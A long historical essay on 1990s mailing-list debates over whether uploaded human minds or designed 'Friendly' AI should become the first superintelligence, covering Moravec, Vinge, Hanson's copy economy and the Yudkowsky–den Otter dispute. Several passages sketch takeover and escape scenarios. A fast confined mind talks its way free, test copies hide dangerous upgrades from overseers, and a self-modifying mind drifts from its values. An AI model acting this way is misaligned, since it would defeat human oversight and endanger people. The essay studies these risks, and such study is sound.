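# Why an uploaded human mind cannot be assumed friendly, and how early Singularity theorists came to argue for designed Friendliness

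## What an upload is and why people expected it to be safe

An upload is a mind produced by scanning a particular human brain and running its functional structure on a computer. No one has made one, but around 2000 a small group of writers on internet mailing lists argued at length about how far to trust such a mind. They expected the first mind smarter than any human to be either an uploaded person or a designed artificial intelligence, and thought it would matter greatly which came first. Some thought an upload would be safer because it would start out as a human being. Others replied that human motives were a poor foundation for great power, and that someone would have to design good conduct into the first smarter-than-human mind.

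### The Singularity and the mailing lists

The participants used "the Singularity" to mean the change that would follow the arrival of smarter-than-human minds. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, finds the first clear statement of the idea in a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. An uploaded person who could improve their own mind, or the computer running it, could also start the process Good described, so the first such mind need not be a machine written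 from scratch.

Much of the early argument took place on the Extropians list, the email forum of the Extropy Institute. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the institute in 1992 to promote their own strand of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom names Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars in that community in the mid-1990s.

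Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become the chief advocate of designed AI, was another member, and by 1999 he was impatient with the group. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new forum for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He passed on three complaints about the Extropians, which were that they rarely discussed what to do now, that nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor. The new forum's rules barred discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, with narrow exceptions. By 2001, Yudkowsky had written a nearly book-length study of how to make an AI benevolent.

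Another list, SL4, began on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky used for how startling a future technology is to people hearing of it. According to a member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an important topic there was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The memoir lists Finney, Hanson, More, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as big names of the period, though the member is unsure who belonged to which list. This uncertainty may not matter much, since SL4's chat room page mentions considerable overlap with the Extropy Institute's crowd.

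The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000, with Yudkowsky as a research fellow. Its founders believed that safe AI should be tackled before nanotechnology and other technological challenges, so the institute took a side in the dispute over uploads.

A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and improve its own program, and so to grow far beyond its first version. Such an AI would need Friendliness, with a capital F. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the word for actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AIs able to make real-world plans, however far those AIs later advance. Unlike ordinary friendliness, the term covers what a mind does, and Yudkowsky expressly did not mean that an AI should have a copy of the human instinct for friendship.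 A warm and affectionate mind could therefore lack Friendliness if its affection gave way under pressure or extended only to a few people.

### How uploading would work

Whole brain emulation is the research term for the technology that would produce uploads. It requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan as a software model, and run the model. The most detailed account of the technology came a few years after the main debate, from people who had been close to that debate. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap that drew on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The participants included Hanson and Eugen Leitl, who is the main defender of uploads in later sections of this report. A group at Carboncopies is now updating the roadmap.

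To scan the brain, a laboratory would first preserve the tissue chemically and cut it into pieces small enough to image. It would then image every piece in enough detail to show the thinnest nerve fibres and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The consensus at the workshop was that this would require a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would next correct distortions in the images, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses, classify the cells, and estimate how each one responds to its inputs. A computer would combine this enormous inventory of parts and connections with mathematical models of how neurons behave, then simulate the brain together with a body and probably an environment.

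Slicing destroys the original brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) compares this destructive method with two others and reports that it is widely expected to become feasible first. In gradual uploading, tiny machines enter the living brain, and each learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it, until nothing biological remains. People on the mailing lists called this a Moravec transfer, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. A nondestructive method would record the brain from outside in enough detail to copy it and leave the original person alive, though no existing scanner comes close to doing this. Chalmers also discusses at length whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. The safety argument can leave both questions aside because it concerns only what the upload would do.

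The important technical point for that argument is that engineers would need to understand little about how a brain works to upload it, much as a person can copy a book in a language they cannot read. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. To emulate a brain, engineers would need a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a region of cortex is organised as it is, or how it produces a thought.

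A successful copy behaves within the range one would expect of the original person. It need not match that person act for act, since brains are noisy and small differences grow. The upload should begin as honest, vain or resentful as the person is. The engineers would have copied these traits without locating them in the brain.

### What changes once a mind is software

Uploads are a worry because a computer makes it easy to speed them up, copy them and let them alter themselves. Without these changes, an upload would pose roughly the same problem as one more person.

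Speed is the clearest case. Yudkowsky's glossary includes the "rod logic", a mechanical computer with molecular parts that Drexler designed on paper. By its figures, a one-kilogram machine would perform about 10²¹ operations a second, ten thousand times the upper estimate of 10¹⁷ for the human brain. If that estimate covers everything an emulation has to compute, an upload running alone on the machine could live through a year of thought in about 53 minutes. The design remains hypothetical, but a much smaller speedup would still be a large advantage. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster than its opponents has more than three months of thinking time for each of their days. Yudkowsky counted human thought at enormously higher speeds as a weak form of superintelligence. In the strong form, the mind differs from ours as ours differs from a chimpanzee's.

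Bostrom (2003) points out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that once one upload exists, a second costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. One trained engineer could become a thousand in an afternoon. Uploads could also be backed up, which would give them a kind of protection against death that no human ruler has had.

An emulated brain can also be edited. Each connection is a stored value that the upload or someone else can change. People already alter their own minds with drugs, training and therapy, but slowly and within biological limits. An upload could change a value, run the result, keep it or restore the earlier version, and try again. Chalmers treats such enhancement as the natural next step after loading a brain into a computer. A seed AI would also rewrite itself, but its makers would have built it for that purpose, from parts whose functions they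 had specified. An upload would be working on an undocumented structure produced by evolution, and could read the state of any neuron and still not know what the neuron was for.

### The case for a human starting point

A simple and rather strong argument against all this is that an AI begins with whatever its makers put in, and they may put in the wrong thing. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It isn't malicious; its programmers wrote down a goal and left out everything else they cared about.

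If uploading preserves memory and personality, as its definition requires, the upload starts with a working conscience, and its makers would not have to write down its values. It remembers being a child and being ill. The people it might harm include its friends and perhaps its children, and it knows what they would count as harm without being given a definition.

Yudkowsky's own work shows how valuable a human starting point could be. *Creating Friendly AI* considers an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky observes that the story alarms people only because they already know this behaviour is unfriendly. Humans share a great deal of mental machinery for making such judgements, mostly without noticing it, and he thought reproducing it in an AI would be far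 harder than choosing which moral conclusions to teach. An upload would have that machinery from the start. He also described the project's aim as a mind that could meet any philosophical crisis "as well and as altruistically as a human". A defender of uploads could fairly ask why the project should not simply begin with a human mind.

Developers could also choose to upload someone with a long public record of decency, whereas a new AI has no record. They could upload several people and let them watch each other. Yudkowsky accepted that groups of humans are often more trustworthy than individuals, because outsiders more easily see through a person's excuses and because a group has fewer selfish goals in common. His list of questions often asked on the mailing lists includes whether an uploaded human, or a community of them, would make a safer first superintelligence, so the idea evidently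 had a following.

But all the evidence for the candidate's good character comes from a life at human speed, among equals, in a brain the candidate could not edit. Anyone who expects the upload to be safe has to assume that this character would survive the loss of all three conditions.

### The argument against relying on it

The opposing argument appears in pieces across the posts and papers of the period. Put in order, it runs:

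1. Human motives include selfishness and a tendency to abuse power.
2. Great power removes the checks that restrain these motives.
3. Self-modification can alter a mind's values, by accident or by choice.
4. So a human origin does not guarantee friendly conduct.

Yudkowsky stated the first premise in almost those words, writing of "an innate, evolved tendency to abuse power" in humans. This claim is about the species and allows for exceptions. A careful selection committee would look for those exceptions, but people who have never held much power have had little chance to show what they would do with it.

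Ambitious people ordinarily need the cooperation of others, who can refuse them, outvote them or arrest them. The second premise is that a mind far ahead of everyone else would escape these checks. Yudkowsky advised AI designers to assume that their AI might acquire advanced nanotechnology on its own, so they could not rely on the existing balance of power to make it cooperate. The same advice applies to an upload with a similar lead. A community of uploads offers some protection, but less if its members are copies of one person, because they would share all their selfish goals. The strength of this premise depends on the size of the lead. If many uploads and many well-equipped humans remained close in capability, some of these checks would still work.

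A contrast that Bostrom drew in 2003 supports the third premise. A mind with one clearly defined top goal has good reason to protect that goal. If it wants X, becoming something that wants Y would make X less likely, so it will decline the change. Humans have competing drives, desires and ideals that shift with mood and circumstance, and may have no top goal at all, so Bostrom concluded that this reasoning need not apply to us. An upload might reduce its anxiety in order to work better and accidentally reduce its concern for other people, because the same circuits served both. Or it might come to regard guilt as a nuisance and remove it deliberately. In either case, the altered mind is the one that judges the next alteration, and it may see nothing to repair.

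The premises support the conclusion in two independent ways. Under the first two, an upload could abuse its power, as powerful people often have, even if its original values stayed intact. The third applies even to a selfless upload, which could still go wrong if it edited its own mind with an imperfect grasp of neuroscience. Anyone who wants to show that uploads are safe has to rule out both possibilities.

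The argument is only that an upload's friendliness cannot be guaranteed. A person may have a tendency to abuse power and never do so, and values that can change may also stay the same or improve. The four steps do not imply that an upload would probably be hostile or that an AI would be better, and a badly specified AI could be much worse. The lack of a guarantee mattered greatly to Yudkowsky because he wanted designers to plan on getting the first transhuman mind right at the first attempt, without any irreversible mistakes. Someone who thinks no mind can meet that standard, or that a misdesigned AI is a greater risk than an uploaded decent person, can accept all four steps and still prefer that the upload go first.

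## 1988 to 1998: early warnings about enhanced and copied humans

Most of that argument was in print well before the disputes of 1999, although nobody had combined its parts. Vernor Vinge suggested in 1993 that evolution had made humans poor candidates for great power, and a few months later Hans Moravec warned about transformed humans who were accountable to no one. In 1994, Robin Hanson described how the values of a population of uploads could change even if no individual upload changed, a problem that the four steps leave out. None of them campaigned for a designed AI. Moravec and Hanson were mostly cheerful about the future they described, and Moravec did not much mind if humanity lost control of it.

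### Moravec's acceptance of succession

Moravec directed a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University when he published *Mind Children* in 1988. Leithauser's New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), quotes at length the book's early description of uploading. A robot surgeon works through the brain of a conscious patient, one thin layer at a time. For each layer, it writes a program that imitates the tissue, and the patient presses a button to switch between the two. Once the patient is satisfied that they feel no different, the surgeon makes the switch permanent and removes the tissue. The button tests whether the copy is faithful, but it can't show how the patient will behave later on a much faster computer.

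Moravec saw uploading as part of a larger change in which the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Humans inherit both genes and culture, and he expected machines to take over the culture. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would no longer depend on human biology.

He did not regard this as a disaster. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile by Platt, he called the robots a continuation of humanity and compared them to a new generation of children, whose arrival nobody describes as the extinction of their parents. Someone who accepts the comparison has less reason to ask whether an upload would be friendly to the people already alive, because they could still consider a successor that displaced those people a success.

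The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because children usually replace their parents by outliving them, whereas Moravec expected superintelligent machines from space to take over an inhabited Earth, though swiftly and painlessly. His optimism also depended on predictions about what those machines would value. In Platt's account, they would grow from programs that humans had written and so should keep many human priorities. Moravec thought they would even be interested enough in their ancestors to recreate them in simulations. Without that interest, the machines would bear little resemblance to children.

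Many readers were appalled. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, called the surgical scene horrific. Leithauser raised a more useful objection, that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that a deathless human may not be human at all. He was thinking mainly of art, which he believed people appreciate across the centuries because they are all helpless against death. But the same doubt applies to an upload's sympathies, because a person with backups in several places may find it harder to take other people's fear of dying seriously.

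Some people still share Moravec's attitude. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) relates an AI researcher's account of a recent dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told the guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The host's reason, which is false, was that people could now upload themselves instead.

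### Vinge on human competitiveness

Vinge did worry about the people already alive. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, compared AI with what he called intelligence amplification. This meant making people superhumanly intelligent through better computers, networks and eventually direct links to the brain. He thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He did not list uploading among the projects, but an upload also has a human mind at its core, and that feature came to trouble him.

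Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have inherited from evolution a tendency to "regard competition in a deadly light". He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in the modern world, where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He wrote that a mind built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one with this evolutionary inheritance at its core.

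Vinge's remark contains the first premise of the later argument and hints at its conclusion. Yudkowsky would make much more of both. Vinge hedged the remark with "might possibly". A new mind would lack the human readiness to fight, but it would also lack the affections that often restrain people from fighting, unless someone built them in. The remark gives a reason to distrust amplified humans but only a weak reason to trust AI.

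Vinge also did not know how to make the new mind benign. He considered two safeguards that he associated with Eric Drexler, physical confinement and built-in rules, and rejected both. A prisoner that thought a million times faster than its jailers would have more than 2,700 years in each of their days to devise helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. An upload on fast hardware could be such a prisoner, so his objection to confining an AI also applies to an upload. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted machines.

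Vinge also touched on the worry about self-modification. He thought that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, or after a few thousand years it will resemble a repeating tape loop. But he asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the person it used to be once it had grown enough. If it has little for its own former self, strangers can hardly expect more. Yet the best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, and that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. He did not settle whether a human origin was more a danger or a reason for hope.

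Five years later, his readers were still debating how much anyone could know about such minds. In a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians email list, Hal Finney examined the idea that posthumans will surpass people by as much as people surpass insects. If so, people could no more analyse posthuman behaviour than insects could understand human society. That would undermine reassurances about uploads as much as warnings, at least once the uploads were far more intelligent than humans.

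### Robots with laws and humans without them

In June 1993, three months after Vinge's paper, Moravec (1993) drew a sharper contrast between humans and machines in *The Age of Robots*. He imagined a mid-21st-century economy in which fully automated corporations support a retired human race. Voters would protect themselves by requiring every corporation to build laws into its software, an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Moravec thought a corporation built this way would have no desire to cheat, but it might interpret its laws creatively, so people would need a period of tuning to make it follow their intended spirit. If a corporation went rogue anyway, the law-abiding ones would have instructions to suppress it.

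A human who converted into an expandable robot would have no such laws built in. Moravec thought that transformed humans with arbitrary power and little accountability "might routinely trample the planet", on purpose or by accident. He proposed exile for people who wanted to go beyond broad human limits. They would give up their legal standing as humans, including their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth, and receive enough money to set up a homestead in space. He suggested that voters might let them leave a copy behind, psychologically modified to prefer staying.

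Moravec observed that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. This anticipates the case for designed AI quite closely. People can specify what a robot wants before it has any power, but a human already has wants.

But Moravec did not think the laws would keep their full force everywhere. If a company failed and left a research division running in space, the division would go on altering itself with no voters to guide it, and its built-in laws would gradually matter less. He still expected such former companies to keep much of corporate law, because minds that could foresee little of the future would hold on to principles that had worked before. When Platt objected that the whole scheme seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how people created it.

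Moravec was just as hopeful about the former humans. He expected them to remain decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath, and he noted that immortals with excellent memories, whatever their origin, would value a good reputation. The first argument covers only changes that a mind makes knowingly. The second gives the former humans a motive to treat possible trading partners well, but people back on Earth might have little to trade. Such decency would have given little protection to people who stayed on Earth too long before transforming, since Moravec himself expected more advanced neighbours to routinely eat them and put their matter and useful thoughts to other purposes.

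### Hanson's economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) guessed that AI would prove very hard. Computers would then match the brain's power before anyone could program them to think, and the first minds to run on them would be uploads. These uploads would keep roughly human motives and abilities because nobody would understand them well enough to redesign them. Hanson's argument therefore relies only on copying, not on the premise about self-modification.

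He illustrated it with a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she may well agree, provided she thinks the copy would find life worth living. That depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. The copy would not need to be raised or sent to law school, and if wages are high, it could even begin in debt and pay off its own computer.

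Uploads who reason this way will keep making copies until the expected wage falls to the lowest they would accept for a copy. A few such uploads are enough to lower wages for the whole profession. There are now more lawyers than before, but many of the original ones lose their jobs, and a large share of the new total are copies of one person.

Wages could stop falling either because uploads refused to make copies for such low pay, or because pay approached the cost of keeping a productive copy running. Hanson thought the first limit would apply if people's values stayed as they are now, since few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence. But uploads who refuse to copy themselves leave fewer successors, so the population comes to consist of those who did not refuse, and wages can fall further.

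An example with invented numbers illustrates the shift. Ann and Beth are uploaded lawyers who are equally able, honest and kind. Running a copy of either costs 15 a year. Beth will make copies only while a copy can earn more than 60 a year, and Ann only while a copy can earn more than 20. Every copy keeps the attitude of its original, and the number of each lawyer's copies doubles every year until the wage falls to her limit. Growing competition lowers the wage from 100 to 60 after four years, and to 20 after ten.

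| Year | Wage | Copies in Ann's line, including Ann | Copies in Beth's line, including Beth | Average limit in the population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 16 | 20.6 |

By the tenth year, Beth's line has fallen from half the population to about 1.5 per cent. The average limit has fallen from 40 to 20.6, even though no one has changed her mind. If a third lawyer arrived who was content for her copies to earn 16, her line could overtake Ann's in the same way.

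Hanson expected selection to favour whatever values brought a line of copies the greatest long-term financial return. People who made copies just because they liked having them would multiply at first, but would eventually fall behind in both wealth and numbers. The uploads that selection favoured would keep leisure that made them more productive and give up luxuries that did not. They would also worry less about death. If a copy ran out of money and lost its computer, they would think of it much as people think of forgetting a party because they were drunk.

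The same kind of selection already acts on human families, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who had averaged nine children per family for a century. He thought the world was changing too fast for evolution to catch up even at that rate. Factories could make uploads as fast as someone would pay for them, and each copy would inherit its original's values far more reliably than a child does. Investors would speed up the selection by lending to the capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who were most likely to repay. Hanson feared that someone might use drugs or even torture to change an upload's values, restarting from the same saved mind after each attempt. He did not recommend this, and he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

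### Why choosing good people would not be enough

Corruption is a problem within a single upload, and its makers could try to prevent it by choosing someone decent, watching for changes and restoring an earlier copy if they saw any. These precautions would not help with Ann and Beth, because both are decent people and restoring either from a backup would bring back the same person with the same limit. Uploading many people so that they can watch each other might restrain a would-be tyrant, but it would also give selection more differences to act on.

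The remedy would have to be a rule about copying that bound nearly everyone, because a few who broke it could outgrow all those who kept it. Hanson doubted that a ban would work without a world government or strong international agreements, and thought people might copy themselves in secret even then. A single upload who controlled all copying could prevent the competition, but everyone would then depend on that upload's character. Hanson later expanded his scenario into a book, and Carl Shulman studied how groups of copies might act together.

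It is less clear that the process would make uploads unfriendly. Accepting low wages is not a moral failing, and lenders would favour people who keep their promises. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse to lend to any copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted, which would give families a reason to repay their loans. But uploads who were kind without gaining from it, for example by giving money to strangers, would be at a disadvantage. An upload might treat ordinary humans well if they were customers or investors and do little for the rest.

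Hanson expected total wealth to rise and did not mean his argument as a warning. He thought that people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. If voters insisted on doing something, he advised taxing uploads. He also advised speeding up the technology, because he thought a delayed transition would be more sudden and more unequal.

Hanson also answered the fear that uploads would take over by force. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that the blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people. He warned against treating them as property or banishing them to space, where Moravec had wanted to send transformed humans. In a footnote, he applied similar reasoning to AIs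 capable of wanting to revolt. He thought peace depended on a web of shared interests, which did not require a human origin.

That web would be hard to maintain in the world he described. One of his examples is an upload in a body seven millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times faster than an ordinary person. Billions of them could live in one high-rise. They might have few friends of ordinary size, and if ordinary people took a week to notice a plot, the uploads would have had the equivalent of about five years to prepare it.

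## 1999 to 2000: the dispute over who should become superintelligent first

Hanson hoped that living and trading together would keep uploads and ordinary people at peace. A contributor to the Extropians list who signed himself den Otter did not expect that to happen. In 1999 and 2000 he and Yudkowsky argued over who should first become a "Power", their word for a superintelligence too far ahead for anyone to resist. Den Otter wanted to upload himself, alone or in a group, and to hold everyone else back until he could. Yudkowsky wanted someone to build an AI as soon as possible. Both assumed that an uploaded stranger might kill them, so the usual argument for starting from a human mind played only a small part in the dispute.

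### Den Otter's case for waiting

By 25 March 1999 the two were arguing in a thread called *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most. He feared "nanowar", a war fought with self-replicating molecular weapons, and expected it before 2015. He thought a seed AI might arrive in 2020, but no human could realistically become the first Power until about 2040. He therefore concluded that people could not be choosy about which kind of Singularity they got.

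Den Otter (1999) replied that they had to be choosy. He wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. He argued that nobody could predict what a Power would do, so everyone else would be at its mercy, whether it began as an AI or as another human. To escape nanowar, he proposed moving to Mars and continuing research on uploading there. He considered molecular weapons the lesser danger because they were fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people.

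This gives den Otter a reason to upload himself but nobody else a reason to let him, as Yudkowsky pointed out within hours. If everyone followed the advice, they would all sabotage one another's projects, and Yudkowsky asked why he should help build a Mars colony for a man who meant to leave him behind. If only one human could ever become a Power, he said, den Otter's chance of being that human started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred. An AI might treat everyone well, so Yudkowsky concluded that even a purely selfish person should want one built quickly. That follows only if the AI's chance of being benevolent is better than one in a hundred, and he gave little argument for that assumption.

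### Who could be trusted to go first

Michael Lorrey (1999), another member of the list, noticed that if everyone guarded against even one Power getting there before them, no one would ever upload, because someone has to be first. A few people would test the technology, those who could afford it would follow, and the rest would upload as it got cheaper. The practical task was to keep unethical people out of the early groups. Lorrey suggested interviews with lie detectors and voice stress analysers, followed by something like an oath of office.

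Den Otter thought this test would catch only bad liars and the openly unstable. Dangerous candidates could trick the machines or bribe the investigators, and the rich and powerful had no reason to take the test. Even an accurate result would describe the person before the change. He wrote that the most benevolent human might turn into a genocidal Power. The reverse could also happen, but he asked whether Lorrey would bet his life on it. Den Otter was as convinced as Yudkowsky that enhancing a mind might change its values.

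Yudkowsky extended the distrust to himself. He wrote that he knew how human motivation worked and that, to protect his own interests, he would trust no mind whose source code he couldn't see. He would sooner rely on Elisson, an AI from his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*, than on himself. Elisson existed only as a plan, so Yudkowsky was comparing known human faults with a design that nobody had yet been able to test for faults. AI now has trouble meeting his standard too. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a commentary on a recent debate between Yudkowsky and other veterans of the list, rejects his "black box arguments" against AI, arguing that people are black boxes too.

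Yudkowsky expected that if a large organisation ever chose the first upload, it would prefer someone like Lee Daniel Crocker, a list member he considered altruistic and respectful of other people's goals. But Crocker, in remarks that Lorrey quoted the same day, said that he wouldn't trust himself if he were in others' place. He said he was an altruist because he needed other people's cooperation, and that his attitude would probably change without that need. If he became a superintelligence and worked out that some people's atoms had a better use, he said, he was "more committed to rationality than to humanity".

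Crocker was open about his reasoning, but a candidate who reasoned the same way and kept quiet about it might well pass a screening panel. In response, Lorrey proposed requiring early uploads to accept hard-wired restrictions, something like Asimov's laws, until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded and could offset the influence of any one of them. But the engineers would not know which parts of a copied brain to change to impose those restrictions.

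### Starting values or an early accident

Crocker jokingly asked whether he belonged on both of Yudkowsky's lists, one of sane people and the other of dangerous people. Yudkowsky answered that Crocker belonged only on the first, because he could hardly put Crocker on "the No-Upload list" when he had not put himself there. He said neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were so intelligent that they would have reached the same truth regardless of their initial ideas.

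He then asked everyone else whether late-stage Powers might be sensitive to their initial conditions, so that a kind person and a cruel one would end up wanting different things, or whether the greater danger might be that a mind only slightly beyond human would run amok before it got that far. Yudkowsky worried about an early disaster, both when he thought about particular people, naming den Otter and Bryan Moss, and when he compared humans with AIs. The next day Moss (1999), who called himself an "ultra egoist", joked that someone like him might regard a whimsical urge to destroy humanity as justifiable suicide.

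The choice of a first upload depends on whether all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the same values. If they do, a saint and a tyrant will eventually agree, so the best candidate is the steadiest one, who is least likely to do anything irreversible before then. If they do not, a candidate who wanted the wrong things from the start could get through the early stage without hurting anyone and still use their power badly later. Crocker's remark about atoms is alarming only if minds do not converge, because otherwise any sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same verdict and there would be no point in choosing someone else.

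Yudkowsky leaned towards convergence because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover an objective morality. In 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). Without convergence, a selection panel has to worry about both a candidate's stability and its values.

In September 1999 Yudkowsky used the same uncertainty to argue against den Otter. If an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives while becoming a Power, then someone could use the same method to create a reliably benevolent Power. If he could not keep them, he would gain little by going first. The first half of this argument supports Lorrey's position at least as much as Yudkowsky's, since one way to use such a method would be to upload a kind person. The second half did not trouble den Otter much. He had already said that he differed greatly from the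 child he once was but still considered himself the same person, and he expected to feel the same way about a greater change, as long as he stayed conscious throughout.

### The first uploads as test subjects

That summer, in a thread about whether intelligence amplification or AI should come first, den Otter had described his plan for uploading. Researchers would upload animals of increasing complexity and then human volunteers, preferably people who did not grasp what uploading could do for them. He imagined serious gamers queuing up for the ultimate game. Once he had been uploaded himself, he would test each improvement on a copy that ran much more slowly than he did, then delete the copy or merge with it. If the test went well, he would adopt the improvement and test the next one.

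Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. The question is practical as well as moral, because an exact copy of den Otter would share his refusal to be at anyone's mercy. The copy would have good reason to hide a dangerous improvement until it could use the improvement. Running the copy slowly would help, but each test is meant to find out whether a change makes the copy more capable. Den Otter suggested that someone might surgically remove the copies' free will, but they would then no longer be a good guide to what the change would do to him.

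Yudkowsky objected to the whole plan. He wrote that the first uploads would be "suicide volunteers", because a rough and destructive scan would probably come before a perfect one. Even after a perfect scan, the harder task of turning the upload into a Power would remain. A healthy uploaded chimpanzee would show that the copying worked, but very little about whether a human mind could become vastly more intelligent and stay sane. He thought that human minds were messy and not designed to tolerate changes to their architecture, and that a person would need the help of an existing superintelligence to stay intact through such changes. If so, a human could not become superintelligent first, which would end the dispute over who should. He inferred this from his view of the technology and admitted that he could be wrong.

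He also compared the odds again, giving den Otter a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six uploads on extremely optimistic assumptions, and AI a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent on extremely pessimistic ones. That made AI ten times the better bet. Den Otter asked who would step into a machine that killed its users nine times out of ten. He also objected to the number six, saying he was willing to upload 600 or 6,000 people as long as they all went at the same time.

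Den Otter also gave outsiders a reason to support him, which is probably his best argument. If the uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, he argued, the altruists among them would protect ordinary people, and the selfish ones would compromise because the matter wasn't worth a lethal fight. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put the chance of survival above 10 per cent for everyone and as high as 50 per cent for the participants.

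Yudkowsky thought the personalities would probably change, and agreed that in this case the outcome would be no worse than with an AI. But he argued that humanity would probably destroy itself before anyone could carry out the plan. He took 2040 as the date for uploading from the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, whose estimate assumed a Manhattan Project-scale effort to upload one person. Uploading thousands at once would have to wait until about 2060, and den Otter wanted to slow AI down in the meantime. Yudkowsky compared this to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, because delay might make uploads more likely relative to AI but would make nanowar more likely than either.

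Den Otter replied that fifty years had passed without a nuclear war and that most people would survive one, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because states take a long time to build nuclear arsenals, which gives their rivals time to match them. With advanced nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could build a complete arsenal from nothing in hours. His case against waiting relied heavily on such a weapon appearing by 2015, and none had. Waiting could still have been dangerous for other reasons.

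### Keeping uploads in step

Den Otter had proposed that a group should upload simultaneously, so that nobody would get the head start that makes a Power irresistible and the members would not have to trust one another. Starting everyone at the same moment would not be enough to ensure this. On fast enough hardware, a lead of a few seconds could amount to days of thought. The members would also have different brains, so an improvement that suited one might take longer to work in another, and whoever benefited first could use the extra intelligence to find the next improvement sooner. Den Otter thought that computers without minds of their own might keep the group together for a while, but conceded that each upload would eventually act in its own interest.

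On 28 November 1999, Yudkowsky described how he would enhance himself. Two uploads would take turns modifying suspended versions of each other, while a third person, who stayed at a normal human level, would supervise. Any of the three would probably have a chance to seize power, so the scheme required people who wouldn't do so. He said a group as selfish as den Otter's would need something more complicated, and asked how den Otter meant to keep its upgrades perfectly synchronised.

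The next day, in a thread called *Uploads and betrayal*, Charles Stross, now well known as a science fiction novelist, asked why anyone expected uploads to attack people: "Where's this paranoia coming from?" (Stross 1999). He argued that if Moravec was right about how much computation a human mind needs, there would at first be more than enough computing material for everyone. Uploads would have to grow enormously before their needs conflicted with those of ordinary people, and since converting the whole solar system into computers would take a long time, that might not happen for many years.

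Stross's argument is a good answer to the claim that uploads would immediately kill for resources, but den Otter was mainly worried about security. An upload that saw other minds as potential rivals might want to strike early, while it still had a lead, even if there were plenty of resources for everyone. A mind that went insane during an upgrade could attack without either motive.

Stross also doubted that anyone knew how hard uploading would be. If important computation takes place inside each neuron, the usual estimates of the brain's computing power could be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. Each upload would then need far more hardware, which would weaken his argument about resources, since it relied on Moravec's much lower figure. But uploads would also be slower and have less of an advantage over everyone else, which is a separate reason for reassurance.

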